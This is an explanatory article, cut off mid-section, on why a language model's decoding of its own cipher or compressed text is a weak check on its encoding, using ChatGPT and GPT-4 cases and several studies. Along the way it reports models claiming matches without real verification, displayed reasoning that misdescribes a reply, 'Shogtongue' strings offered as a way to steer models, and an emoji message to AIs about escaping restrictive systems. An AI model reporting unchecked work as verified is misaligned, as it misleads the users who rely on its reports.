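# When a language model's decoding does not match its own encoding: how far self-verification can be trusted

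## What encoding, decoding and checking mean

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. People use language models for writing, programming and translation, and sometimes for small puzzles such as encoding a phrase. Encoding means turning a text into another form by a fixed rule, and decoding means recovering the original text. For example, moving every letter three places along the alphabet encodes CAT as FDW. A careful user may ask the model to do both, reasoning that if decoding returns the original phrase, the encoding must have been correct.

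That reasoning is flawed because a model will sometimes report a perfect match even though a correct decoding program turns the coded text into something else. The error matters little in a secret message to a friend, but people rely on the same kind of check when a model reviews its own translation, calculation or program. Codes make the failure easy to study because ordinary software can determine what a coded text contains.

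### Tokens, context and tools

Models take in and produce text in units called tokens. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token can be one character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and in English it averages about four characters. "Red", "red" and "red" with a space in front may each become a different token. Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) explain in *SubTokenTest* that the model has to infer a token's spelling from patterns in its training text, because it receives the token without a list of its letters.

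A cipher therefore takes a model more steps than it seems to. To encode, the model has to break each token into letters and replace each one. To decode, it has to replace the letters and join them into words. Hou and colleagues tested nine models on Morse code and on shift ciphers, which move each letter a fixed number of places. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 40% and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 43% on exact match, which counts an answer only if every character is right. Both averaged 0.96 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, so even their wrong answers were off by only about one character in fifteen. These models date from 2025, and stronger ones have come out since.

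Both are reasoning models, which write out working before the visible answer, where they can spell tokens out letter by letter. This working matters a good deal. OpenAI's o4-mini, another reasoning model, fell from 38% to 14% when the researchers switched its reasoning setting from high to low.

It is less clear than popular accounts suggest how much tokenization causes such errors. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight freely downloadable models on counting the letters in a word. With reasoning off and no worked examples, accuracy was 97.7% for English words that fit in one token and 46.2% for those that took six or more. But words with many tokens are also long, and *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025), which tested models of the GPT-4o generation, found that word length and the size of the correct count predicted counting errors better than tokenization did.

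Random strings offer a cleaner test, since Larni and colleagues matched them to the English words in length, but tokenizers cut them into smaller pieces, about 1.9 characters per token against 3.2 for the words. The random strings were easier in 23 of the 25 comparisons that showed a significant difference, but another 172 comparisons showed none, so the effect looks real but inconsistent. It is clearer for letter position, which a shift cipher must preserve, than for counting. Uzan and Pinter found that the longer the token around a letter, the worse models were at saying where in the word the letter stood.

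A language model works from its context. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page for developers using its Claude models, defines this as all the text the model can refer to when generating a response, including the response itself. The context keeps earlier turns of the conversation, so when a user asks a model to encode a phrase and then asks it to decode the result, the original phrase is usually still there to copy.

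Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." If a developer has connected a tool, the model can write a request in a set format, and other software carries out the operation and returns the result to the context as text. Without a tool, the model generates the sentence "I decoded this and it matches" token by token, just as it generated the encoding. That sentence reads the same whether or not the model carefully worked through the text letter by letter.

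### Three comparisons

Call the original phrase *x* and the encoded text that the model produces *z*. The true decoding of *z* is what a correct program recovers from it under the agreed rule. The reported decoding is what the model gives as the decoding of *z*. These four texts allow three separate questions:

1. Is *z* the right encoding of *x*?
2. Is the reported decoding the true decoding of *z*?
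3. Is the reported decoding the same as *x*?

When a model outputs "it matches", it answers only question 3. Anyone can answer that question by comparing two phrases, without looking at *z*. Someone who plans to send the coded message needs the answer to question 1.

In a shift cipher every text has exactly one encoding and every encoding has exactly one reading, and this ties the answers together. If the encoding is right, its true decoding is *x*, so an honest decoding has to match. If the encoding is wrong, its true decoding is something other than *x*, and a match can come about only through a second error. A match therefore means that both steps are right or that both are wrong. Take CAT again, with an agreed shift of three:

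| Encoded text | Places moved back | Reported decoding | Match with CAT? | Where the error is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDW | 3 | CAT | yes | no error |
| GEX | 4 | CAT | yes | both steps |
| GEX | 3 | DBU | no | encoding |
| FDW | 2 | DBU | no | decoding |

If the agreed shift is three but a model shifts CAT by four, it writes GEX. If it then decodes GEX with the same wrong shift, it gets CAT back and can truthfully report a match, while a recipient who applies the agreed shift reads DBU. A mismatch does prove that something went wrong, but not which step failed. A model that reports DBU may have decoded a bad encoding correctly or a correct encoding badly, so a user who discards the encoded text on seeing DBU may be discarding a correct encoding.

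Encoding and decoding errors can also cancel when the model isn't following a consistent wrong rule. The model may copy *x* from its context or replace a garbled decoding with more likely words. In both cases, the reported decoding no longer depends only on *z*.

Translators met this problem long before language models. *Round-Trip Translation* (Somers, 2005) gives an example in which the online translator Babelfish turns "tit for tat" into "melharuco para o tat", which is meaningless in Portuguese, and then back into a flawless "tit for tat". In another example, an acceptable Italian sentence inviting readers to a home page came back into English as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page". Somers also compared outward and return quality for four texts and five translation systems. The correlation was −0.04, effectively zero, when measured by BLEU, which scores overlap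 with a human translation, but 0.61 with a second overlap score. The strength of the result therefore depends on the score used, and Somers warned that both scores reward shared vocabulary even where the sentence makes no sense. Unlike with a cipher, a mismatch in translation need not mean an error, because even two good human translators would not return the original word for word.

Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, measured how much a round trip can hide, using operator manuals for farm machinery in 24 languages besides English. Each test passage had one planted error, such as a service interval of 300 hours instead of 30, or a "must" weakened to "should". A small language model translated the passages back into English, and automatic rules checked whether the error was still visible. Excluding deleted conditions, 87% of the errors were visible before the model had any special training,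 and 67% were visible after it was trained on other manuals from the same manufacturer. For weakened obligations, the figure fell from 94% to 30%. The trained model had learned the manufacturer's standard English and was restoring the original instruction where the translation had lost it. Its scores on ordinary measures of translation quality rose during the same training, even though it became less useful for finding mistakes.

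In the same study, Oksanen addressed question 1 directly by training the same small model to read the English and the translation together and report any difference. Detection of planted errors rose from 22% to 90%. The model still missed more than a third of the changed units, and most of the alerts that Oksanen checked on genuine Finnish translations were false. The study covers one manufacturer and one small model, so the exact percentages will not carry over to other settings, but detection will probably also improve wherever a decoder has learned what the original is supposed to look like.

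Hiding the original from whoever decodes is a partial remedy. For *Translation and cross-cultural adaptation of the Mayo High Performance Team Scale*, a project to translate a medical teamwork questionnaire into Brazilian Portuguese, two native English speakers translated the Portuguese back without having seen the English. The report still cautions that agreement between the back-translation and the original does not guarantee a good translation. Blinding prevents copying but does not catch a mistake that both directions share. For that reason, *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026), a proposal for software that people and AI write together, treats a good round trip only as a sign of internal consistency and relies on independent checks for correctness.

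### How much a "match" is worth

That a match can hide an error does not make it worthless. Its worth depends on two rates: how often the check returns "match" when the encoding is right, and how often it does so when the encoding is wrong. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to checks of this kind:

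odds of being right after "match" = odds before × (chance of "match" if right ÷ chance of "match" if wrong)

If the two chances are equal, the ratio is 1 and the check has added nothing, however confident its wording.

Suppose a model encodes 100 phrases and gets 70 right. A lenient checker returns "match" for 98% of the right encodings and 90% of the wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.09 (98/90). On average, it passes 68.6 right encodings and 27 wrong ones, so the probability that an encoding is right rises from 70% to about 72% once it has passed. A strict checker returns "match" for 95% of the right encodings and 2% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 47.5. It passes 66.5 right encodings and 0.6 wrong ones on average, so an encoding that has passed is right with a probability of about 99%. Someone who tested both checkers only on correct encodings would prefer the lenient one, because it passes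 98% of them rather than 95%.

Real checkers can be about as uninformative as the lenient one. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) gives figures for models that solve mathematics problems and then judge their own solutions. The version based on Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model from 2024, approved all 385 of its right answers and also 100 of its 115 wrong ones, so its approval raised the probability that an answer was right only from 77% to 79%. It rejected only 15 answers, but all of them were wrong. A version based on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B solved fewer problems, but its approval was more informative. It approved 266 of its 295 right answers and only 70 of its 205 wrong ones, so its approval raised the probability from 59% to 79%.

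*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of models that act as checkers, reports that many of them accept answers too readily, but not all do. One checker, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. With those rates, it would give the correct verdict about 72% of the time in the invented example, the same as the lenient checker, but an answer it passed would have a nearly 99% chance of being right. A checker's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how likely an answer is to be right when the checker reports a "match".

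How often a check's verdict is right also depends on the starting rate of errors. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested AI systems that flag invented references in academic papers. If 2% of references are invented, a flag from the best independent system is right about one time in six, even though by the formula above that flag multiplies the odds of an invented reference by more than nine. With ciphers, a low starting rate of errors can make a bad check look good. If the model in the hypothetical example got 99 out of 100 encodings right, 99% of the lenient checker's matches would also be right, nearly all because the encoding was already accurate.

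All of this depends on measuring the two rates on the writer's own mistakes. The AceMath figure of 2.0% comes instead from wrong answers that researchers made by corrupting right ones. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, argues that these are the wrong errors to test on, because a checker from the same family as the writer tends to share its blind spots. It may catch artificial errors easily and still pass the ones that the writer actually makes.

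Repeating a check also helps less when each round tends to miss the same errors. Han considers a theoretical case where half of the answers are right and each check passes every right answer and, on average, 30% of the wrong ones. If the checks were independent, an answer that passed five of them would have a 99.8% chance of being right. If their verdicts on wrong answers have a correlation of 0.3, the chance falls to 95.3%, so about twenty times as many of the answers that pass are wrong. The errors left after several checks are the ones the checker tends to miss, so another round mostly passes them again. If the checker never catches a certain kind of error, repeating the check will not remove it. For example, a model that moves letters back four places instead of three will decode GEX as CAT every time. Han advises changing the kind of check, for example by using a different family of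 model or a tool. For GEX, a short program that moves each letter back three places is enough, provided that something actually runs it.

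## ChatGPT encodes FRIENDS and decodes FRIENDSHIP (2023)

In 2023 Davi Ottenheimer, a security engineer, planned a small series of cipher tests for ChatGPT but gave up after the first task. The account appears in *ChatGPT Still Fails at Even Basic Ciphers (Broken Caesar)*, a post on the blog of flyingpenguin, the security firm that Ottenheimer heads. The task was to encode FRIENDS with a Caesar cipher that shifts each letter three places along the alphabet. ChatGPT gave ILQGHVLW. When Ottenheimer prompted it again, it replied that ILQGHVLW deciphers to FRIENDSHIP.

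Both answers are wrong, as anyone with a pencil can confirm:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | F | R | I | E | N | D | S | | | |
| Right encoding | I | U | L | H | Q | G | V | | | |
| ChatGPT's encoding | I | L | Q | G | H | V | L | W | | |
| True decoding of ChatGPT's encoding | F | I | N | D | E | S | I | T | | |
| Reported decoding | F | R | I | E | N | D | S | H | I | P |

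Even someone who did not know the shift could have caught the error by counting letters. A shift cipher replaces each letter with exactly one letter, so the encoded text must be as long as the original. ChatGPT encoded the seven letters of FRIENDS as eight letters, then decoded those eight as the ten letters of FRIENDSHIP.

ChatGPT's encoding, ILQGHVLW, still contains every letter of the right answer except U, but in the wrong order and with an extra L and a W. ChatGPT seems to have made most of the substitutions correctly but misplaced the letters. That would fit the trouble with letter positions that Uzan and Pinter measured in later models, although one word is weak evidence for it.

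The decoding went wrong in a different way. FRIENDSHIP and the true decoding, FINDESIT, agree only in their first letter, so one or two mistakes in shifting letters back three places would not turn ILQGHVLW into FRIENDSHIP. The word probably came from somewhere other than the encoded text. ChatGPT may have extended FRIENDS, which was still in the context, to the common word FRIENDSHIP. It may also have guessed a familiar word from the first letter or two. Pasting ILQGHVLW into a new conversation without FRIENDS would have helped distinguish these explanations, but Ottenheimer does not report trying it.

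The exchange fails all three comparisons. ILQGHVLW is not the correct encoding of FRIENDS, it does not decode to FRIENDSHIP, and FRIENDSHIP is not FRIENDS. Because the two words differ, this was not a false match, and a user who compared them would have seen the problem. But if ChatGPT had left off the last three letters of FRIENDSHIP, its reported decoding would have matched the original, and anyone who decoded ILQGHVLW correctly would still have read FINDESIT.

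### A second attempt with the right length

Ottenheimer also reports another attempt at encoding FRIENDS, in which ChatGPT gave IULHKAP. This has seven letters, and the first four are correct:

| Original | F | R | I | E | N | D | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right encoding | I | U | L | H | Q | G | V |
| ChatGPT's encoding | I | U | L | H | K | A | P |
| Places moved | +3 | +3 | +3 | +3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
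| True decoding of ChatGPT's encoding | F | R | I | E | H | X | M |

Ottenheimer worked out that the shift changed direction after the fourth letter. N should have moved forward to Q but moved back to K, and D and S also moved back. Every letter moved the right distance, so a correct *decoding* step would have produced the same last three letters.

Counting the letters or glancing at the first few does not catch this error. Ottenheimer found it by shifting the letters back, which gave FRIEHXM instead of FRIENDS.

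Only the first comparison applies here, because Ottenheimer gives no decoding of IULHKAP by ChatGPT. If ChatGPT had decoded it with the same change of direction, moving the first four letters back and the last three forward, it would have recovered FRIENDS. It could then have truthfully reported a match even though the encoding was wrong, as in the earlier example of CAT and GEX.

### GPT-4 and an invented word

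FRIENDS is an ordinary word, and a model may have seen it in coded form during training. A user tried to rule that out in *ChatGPT Hacks*, a spring 2023 thread on the Straight Dope message board. Other users had noticed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, handled ROT13 rather well. People have long used ROT13, which shifts each letter 13 places, to hide spoilers online, so the training text probably contained many examples. The user therefore made up a word, "Mawplophinating", and asked GPT-4 to encode it in ROT13.

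GPT-4 encoded "Mawplophinating" as "Znjcybucvangvat" instead of "Znjcybcuvangvat", swapping a *c* and a *u*. Its version decodes to "Mawplohpinating", with the *p* and *h* swapped. All 15 letters are present, so counting them or checking which ones occur would not reveal the error. A reader comparing "Mawplohpinating" with the original could easily miss it too, because neither is a familiar word.

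The user also ran the word through OpenAI's public tokenizer, which split it into "M", "aw", "pl", "oph" and "inating". Both swapped letters fall inside "oph", as one would expect if the model has trouble with the order of letters within a token. But the much longer "inating" came through intact. The tokenizer also did not yet support GPT-4, so the model may have split the word differently.

A shift of 14 went much worse. GPT-4 gave "Nboxqmvqbwjupq", which is one letter short, and the user noticed that its first two letters had moved only one place. Without the stray *o* in third position, the first five letters are N, b, x, q, m, which is M, a, w, p, l moved forward by one. Applying a shift of 14 to a word already in ROT13 would also give a shift of one, because 13 + 14 = 27, one more than a full turn of the alphabet. If the user asked both questions in the same conversation, GPT-4 may have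 started from its earlier answer instead of the original word, but five letters are too few to tell.

Counting letters catches two of the four wrong encodings in these two accounts, ILQGHVLW and Nboxqmvqbwjupq, but misses IULHKAP and Znjcybucvangvat. It is a good first check because it takes a few seconds and never rejects a correct encoding, but it does not replace decoding the text with a program.

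### What these anecdotes can show

The arithmetic in both accounts is correct, and anyone can check that ILQGHVLW decodes to FINDESIT. Readers have to trust only that ChatGPT produced the text. One such case refutes the idea that a model's reported decoding always depends on what the encoded text contains.

The post cannot show how often ChatGPT's decoding fails to match its encoding. Ottenheimer describes a few exchanges about one word and abandoned the rest of the tests, so there is no count of successes to compare with the failures. The attempts also differ from each other, which suggests that a third or fourth might have given another result. Ottenheimer is openly hostile to ChatGPT, and the post later compares the marketing of AI with tobacco advertising. This hostility has no bearing on the letters ChatGPT produced, but it may have influenced which exchanges Ottenheimer thought worth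 publishing, and someone whose first test had succeeded would have had less to write about.

The post does not name the version of ChatGPT either, and in 2023 the version made a large difference. In a companion thread, *Do you know anyone who is literate in ROT13?*, a user asked GPT-3.5 in ROT13 whether it could read ROT13. The reply, also in ROT13, decoded to nonsense about a "list of set-safe signatures". GPT-4 correctly decoded a whole ROT13 sentence, though its own ROT13 included non-words such as "computerity". When the user switched to a shift of 14, GPT-4 replied that the text seemed scrambled and asked for a clearer version. That answer was unhelpful, but it did not mislead the user about the message's contents, whereas FRIENDSHIP looked like a successful decoding.

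### How later models do

Later models do much better on informal tests of this kind. Tom Burkert's *LLMs are getting better at character-level text manipulation* (October 2025) compared model generations on counting characters, changing characters in a sentence, and solving encodings and ciphers. Burkert was surprised that the newest generation, which included GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, could solve such tasks when earlier generations could not. However, GPT-5 still made at least one error in most of the ciphers that Hou and colleagues gave it.

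In *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, Sweigart (2026) sent one ROT13 message to several chatbots in April 2026. The message asked whether the model understood the text and told it to "call me by name: Christopher" if it did. Three models replied to Christopher by name. OpenAI's Instant 5.2 did so after 7 seconds of reasoning, DeepSeek's instant model after 21 seconds, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro after some reasoning for which Sweigart gives no time. Sweigart mentions no tools, and none appear in the displayed reasoning. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 gave no answer because a safety filter paused the chat. According to Anthropic's help page, text resembling a cipher can trigger the filter by mistake.

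DeepSeek's displayed reasoning is the most informative because it includes the steps that seem to have gone wrong in 2023. It spells out the message, replaces each letter and joins the results into words. For the two longest words, it also checks that the decoded and coded versions have the same number of letters, ten for UNDERSTAND and eleven for CHRISTOPHER. The same check would have ruled out decoding ILQGHVLW as FRIENDSHIP, since the first has eight letters and the second has ten.

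Gemini's displayed reasoning describes the reply as "in all caps", but the reply is in sentence case. Sweigart thought the displayed text had been edited down, so the error may come from a summary rather than the model's full reasoning. Either way, the description would have misled a user who relied on it.

Sweigart's test is also easier than Ottenheimer's. It involved no encoding, the message was ordinary English, and a model could pass by recognising the cipher and working out the name without getting every other letter right. In ROT13, shifting a letter thirteen places forward or back gives the same result, so the reversed direction that caused the errors in IULHKAP would not have mattered.

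Encoding appears to be harder than decoding. *Base64Bench* found that models were generally better at decoding than encoding Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as plain characters. In its tests on random strings of about 130 characters, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet decoded 58% perfectly and encoded 42% perfectly. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, found a similar gap for GPT-4o, which they tested without tools in December 2024. When letters were shifted by three, GPT-4o decoded all 25 samples of English words correctly but encoded only 16. It wrote out the letter replacements only when decoding, which may explain part of the difference.

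Decoding is an unreliable check on the model's own encoding. A wrong encoding usually decodes to nonsense like FINDESIT, and the decoder has to read that nonsense accurately to expose the mistake. But the model was least reliable on nonsense words, correctly decoding only 7 of 25 samples.

Reasoning before answering did not immediately fix the problem. In February 2025 Musawi and Lu asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to encode the nonsense words "rakibo zlmqwe" with a shift of three. It failed in all five attempts. In four of them the only error was a swap of two neighbouring letters, the same mistake GPT-4 had made with "Mawplophinating". Some of R1's written reasoning was correct even though the final answer was wrong. R1 decoded the coded version correctly, but its reasoning repeatedly flagged the answer as possibly wrong because it made no sense in English.

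A tool for running code would have helped more. When Musawi and Lu asked GPT-4o to write a short program for the cipher and also give the answer, its answers were no more accurate than before, because it could not run the program. The researchers then ran the programs themselves, and every one produced the correct output.

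## GPT-4 restores its own compressed text (2023)

In April 2023 people began letting GPT-4 invent its own encoding, whereas in the cipher tests the user had chosen the rule. They asked it to compress a text into as few characters as possible. It could use any abbreviations, symbols or emoji, because only GPT-4 would read the result. The programmer Victor Taelin seems to have tried this first, and Greg Fodor, who posts as gfodor, made it popular on Twitter. Pirate Wires (2023), a technology publication, printed Fodor's prompts on 5 April. In the compression prompt, Fodor told GPT-4 "This is for yourself" and asked for something that would give "near-identical results as the original text" in a new session.

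According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT made up its own language to expand its memory* (2023), the writer Jeremy Nguyen advised users to get around GPT-4's limited context by having it compress a long conversation and pasting the result into a new one. Nguyen wrote that this extended conversations "by 5-10x easily".

On 4 April, Fodor posted the string `2Pstory@shoggothNW$RCT_magicspell=#keyRelease^1stHuman*PLNs_Freed` and asked people not to enter it into GPT-4. The headlines that followed were about a private language. BGR's *ChatGPT Just Invented Its Own Language* reported that GPT-4 responded to the string with a story about rebels fighting shoggoths, shape-shifting monsters from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction. When someone asked what to call the language, Fodor suggested "Shogtongue".

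### Copying from the context

Pirate Wires noticed that GPT-4 tended to return the original text exactly when decoding in the same session that had produced the compressed text, but that decoding in a new session, or for another user, took "some trial and error".

The likely reason is that in the same session GPT-4 could copy the original from its context without using the symbols at all.

One user's published conversation shows that the symbols may matter little when GPT-4 restores a compressed text. The user gave GPT-4 a passage of about 140 words on lambda calculus, a formal system in mathematical logic, and GPT-4 reduced it to eleven abbreviations. When the user asked for the original, GPT-4 returned the whole passage word for word, including a stray space in "lambda- terms". The abbreviation for that clause was just "untypedNTerm", so the space almost certainly came from the original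 text earlier in the conversation.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes parts of a language model that do this kind of copying. Token induction heads make tokens from earlier text more likely in the output. Concept induction heads carry over whole words and their meaning, which is useful in translation. When the researchers disabled the token heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. The study did not involve compressed text, but it helps to explain the difference between the two sessions. In a new conversation, the token heads still work but have only the abbreviations to copy, so the model has to supply most of the wording.

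Decoding in the same conversation is therefore a nearly worthless check, because GPT-4 can return the original almost as easily after a useless compression as after a good one.

### Decoding in a fresh conversation

A better test is to open a new conversation, paste in only the compressed text and ask the model to decode it. A program should then compare the result with the original, because a person reading quickly will miss small changes. Since April 2025 ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's past chats, so the user needs to switch that feature off before starting the new conversation.

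Even then, the model may have memorized the text in training. Pirate Wires tried the test on Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up". GPT-4 restored the full lyrics imperfectly but restored the chorus exactly every time, for several users in several sessions. Pirate Wires concluded that shorter texts survive better. That may be right, but the chorus is also one of the best known in pop music and probably appeared many times in GPT-4's training data. The compressed text may have done little more than identify the song. Pirate Wires could have tested this by giving GPT-4 only the song's title in another new conversation and asking for the chorus.

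The passage on lambda calculus has the same weakness, since it reads like part of an encyclopedia article. A fairer test would use text the user has just written, with a few arbitrary names and numbers that a model could not guess.

### A private code or ordinary abbreviations

Fodor believed that compression prompts revealed dialects already present in GPT-4, and that there were many of these "shogtongues". In messages to Pirate Wires, Fodor suggested that people could learn them to steer the model more directly than English allows, since changing one token could have "huge outsized results".

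The idea had some basis, because conversations with the same version of GPT-4 run on the same trained network. GPT-4 might therefore compress text in one conversation using conventions that it could decode in another without being given them. Taelin's first screenshots showed compression and decoding in separate sessions, so GPT-4 could not have copied the original text from its context. Taelin later lost the prompts, rebuilt them and got the effect again.

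But Taelin didn't think that GPT-4 had a language of its own. In a note on the replication, Taelin called the prompt "silly", asked people to stop hyping it and described the result as "just GPT trying to make abbreviations".

The compressed texts support Taelin's reading. "TypLmbC" is a natural abbreviation for "typed lambda calculus", and "funcs_appl" for "functions can be applied". Fodor's string contains "story", "shoggoth", "magicspell" and "Human", so a person who knew Lovecraft could also write a story from it. The string is also poor evidence of accurate decoding, because any story about shoggoths will look like a success unless someone compares it with an original.

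If GPT-4 had a native code, it should be able to read that code wherever it runs. TechRadar's *ChatGPT made its own language to extend conversations, and it's getting freaky* quotes Nguyen's observation that "GPT-4 via API struggles", which refers to GPT-4 when other programs access it. This is harder to reconcile with a native code, but the reports give no counts, and the two services may have used different settings or versions of the model. Nguyen also found that GPT-3.5 could not read the compressed text. That failure doesn't show whether GPT-4 has a native code, because a weaker model may simply be worse at guessing abbreviations.

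Taelin also noticed that the compressed passage took up more tokens than the original. It had fewer characters, but emoji and unusual abbreviations use more tokens than common words. Context size is measured in tokens, so the compression used more space instead of saving it.

A small pilot by Trukhina and Vashkelis (2026), in *SemanticZip*, compared several kinds of compressed text. The researchers wrote five test cases, including a travel plan and a request for a computer program, and listed the facts and instructions in each. A separate model then had to recover those items without seeing the original:

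| Compressed form | Tokens saved | Items recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Careful prose | 19.1% | 96.1% |
| Shorthand in plain characters | 46.5% | 79.4% |
| Shorthand with many emoji | 34.7% | 68.4% |

Emoji saved tokens here, unlike in Taelin's example, but plain shorthand such as "LIS/4d" for four days in Lisbon did better on both measures. When the decoder failed on plain shorthand, it mostly left items out and rarely invented them. With five cases and one decoder, the exact figures mean little, but nothing in them suggests that strange symbols suit a model better than ordinary words.

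### Exact and approximate recovery

In spring 2023, Gilbert, Sandborn and colleagues ran a more systematic test on excerpts from ten short stories in *Semantic Compression With Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4 write its own prompts for compression and decompression, then used a separate chat to decode each text. They also tried one prompt for lossless compression, which allows perfect recovery, and another for preserving only the meaning. For comparison, they gave these two prompts to GPT-3.5 and ran the stories through Zlib, a standard compression program.

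The researchers measured accuracy with edit distance and cosine similarity. Edit distance counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, which the researchers scaled so that 0 means the texts are identical. Cosine similarity compares the texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and a score of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction.

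| Method | Reduction in size | Edit distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, its own prompt | 82.5% | 0.510 | 0.923 |
| GPT-4, lossless prompt | 42.3% | 0.194 | 0.976 |
| GPT-4, meaning prompt | 77.2% | 0.556 | 0.936 |
| GPT-3.5, lossless prompt | 38.3% | 0.573 | 0.743 |
| GPT-3.5, meaning prompt | 76.8% | 0.556 | 0.930 |
| Zlib, strongest setting | 46.9% | 0 | 1 |

Zlib compressed the stories to a smaller size than GPT-4 did with the lossless prompt, and it recovered every character. Asking for lossless compression helped GPT-4, which came close to perfect recovery on four of the ten stories. But a user who has only the compressed text cannot tell whether GPT-4 will recover the story that accurately. Some of the stories, such as "The Lottery" and "Flowers for Algernon", are also famous enough that GPT-4 may have memorized parts of them. GPT-3.5 did much worse with the same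 instruction. Its "compressed" version of "Cat Person" was about 71% longer than the original, and its reconstruction of that story was its least accurate.

The case for approximate recovery is stronger. With its own prompt, GPT-4 cut the stories to less than a fifth of their size and still scored 0.923 for similarity of meaning. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that it had preserved the essence of the texts, but acknowledged that it made them that small by discarding key information.

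The score of 0.923 is hard to interpret without a baseline score for two unrelated stories. GPT-3.5's poor lossless reconstructions still scored 0.743, so the useful part of the scale may be fairly narrow. GPT-3.5 also scored nearly as high as GPT-4 when prompted to preserve only the meaning, which suggests that compressing a story into its gist did not require an ability specific to GPT-4.

A rebuilt text can also get a high similarity score while missing important details. In *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression*, Zou, Tong and Li (2026) deleted words from BBC news articles and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rebuild the text from the rest. When they kept half of the characters and chose the deletions by word frequency, the rebuilt text scored 0.93 on BERTScore, another measure of similarity in meaning, but contained only 72% of the original mentions of names and similar details. When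 they kept a tenth, the score fell only to 0.85, while the share of mentions fell to 27%. In one example, "general election" came back as "general Kennedy". The share of mentions matters more than the similarity score to a reader who needs to know who did what, though 0.85 may be encouraging to one who wants the gist.

Gilbert and colleagues also tried the method on computer code. GPT-4 described six short Python functions in English, compressed the descriptions, and then, in a new conversation, wrote functions from the compressed versions. Four were correct. The other two handled individual characters where the originals handled whole strings. GPT-4 made the same two mistakes when it worked from the full descriptions, so the errors must have arisen in describing the functions or in writing them again, rather than in compression. Comparing only the original and final functions would not have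 shown this.

Gilbert and colleagues never decoded the stories in the conversation where they were compressed, so the study cannot show how much copying would have improved the scores. In a shorter, later version, they warn that the sample was small and that the results are hard to reproduce because the models change without notice. That version also drops an earlier claim that compression could make room for about five times as many tokens. The study had measured size in bytes, and Taelin's example showed that a text with fewer characters may still need more tokens.

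### Codes without a fixed rule

Unlike a shift cipher, GPT-4's abbreviations have no true decoding that anyone can work out, because GPT-4 never set down a rule for them. "strongThrmDesire" suggests a desire for strong theorems, but no program can determine which sentence it stands for. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether GPT-4 encoded the passage correctly, or whether its reported decoding is the true one. A user can still check whether the reported decoding matches the original, and this check is informative if the decoding was done in a fresh conversation, where GPT-4 could not see the original.

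Without an original, even that comparison is impossible. Adele Lopez faced this situation with a message in emoji and mathematical symbols that was meant for AI systems. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Lopez reports asking several models to translate it, with no context except that it was intended for an AI. One line showed a chain, a cross and an SOS sign, followed by an arrow to a spool of thread, a needle and a face with a dotted outline. The models read it as follows:

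| Model | Meaning of the line, in brief |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | Breaking the chains of distress makes healing possible |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Being free to ask for help makes it possible to mend what is broken |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Escaping from restrictive systems |
| Kimi-K2 | When big systems' safety nets snap, small repairs save people who would otherwise vanish |

All four readings involve a restraint or support that is broken or gone, and three involve repair. The break is a release in ChatGPT's version but a disaster in Kimi's. Claude Sonnet 4 repeatedly responded that the message had no meaning.

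Lopez concluded that the message communicated something but that "the fidelity is rather poor", and attributed the shared themes to the emoji's ordinary associations. That seems right, since a needle and thread suggest mending to people too, and all these models learned from large amounts of human writing. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of a private code. The test was also informal and covered only one message, and Lopez asked some of the models for a more direct translation after their first answer.

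Writing down the rule removes the ambiguity. Taelin recommended lookup tables, where the user and the model agree beforehand on a short stand-in for each common word. *Lossless Prompt Compression via Dictionary-Encoding and In-Context Learning* (2026) tests a similar approach by including a dictionary for the compressed text in the prompt. The study measures decompression because it has one right answer, but cautions that a model may understand the compressed text and still make small mistakes when writing out the original. With a dictionary, a user can also recover the original without the model, using a short program that replaces each code with the phrase it stands for.

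## Ciphers decoded towards likely words (2023 to 2025)

A shift cipher has a fixed rule, so researchers can compare a model's decoding with the correct one. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) did this for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Embers of Autoregression*. Because both models had learned mainly by predicting the next word of internet text, the researchers predicted beforehand that the models would decode a message more accurately when the answer was likely English text, even though likelihood has no bearing on how the cipher works.

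They took 100 sentences from GlobalVoices, an online news service. A smaller language model then replaced some of the words with unlikely ones of the same length. For a third set, the researchers shuffled the altered sentences, leaving only the first and last words in place. One sentence changed as follows:

| Set | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Likely | Are they now building a bridge of their own? |
| Less likely | Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own? |
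| Unlikely | Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own? |

GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences correctly from ROT13, but only 13% of the unlikely ones. The rule is the same for every sentence, and McCoy and colleagues confirmed that the coded versions were about equally improbable as text, so the difference came from how likely the decoded sentences were. Poor spelling doesn't explain the failures, because GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 words that each fit in a single token.

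### Why predicting text has this effect

McCoy and colleagues explain the result with Bayes' rule. Given a coded text, the chance of each possible answer is proportional to a product:

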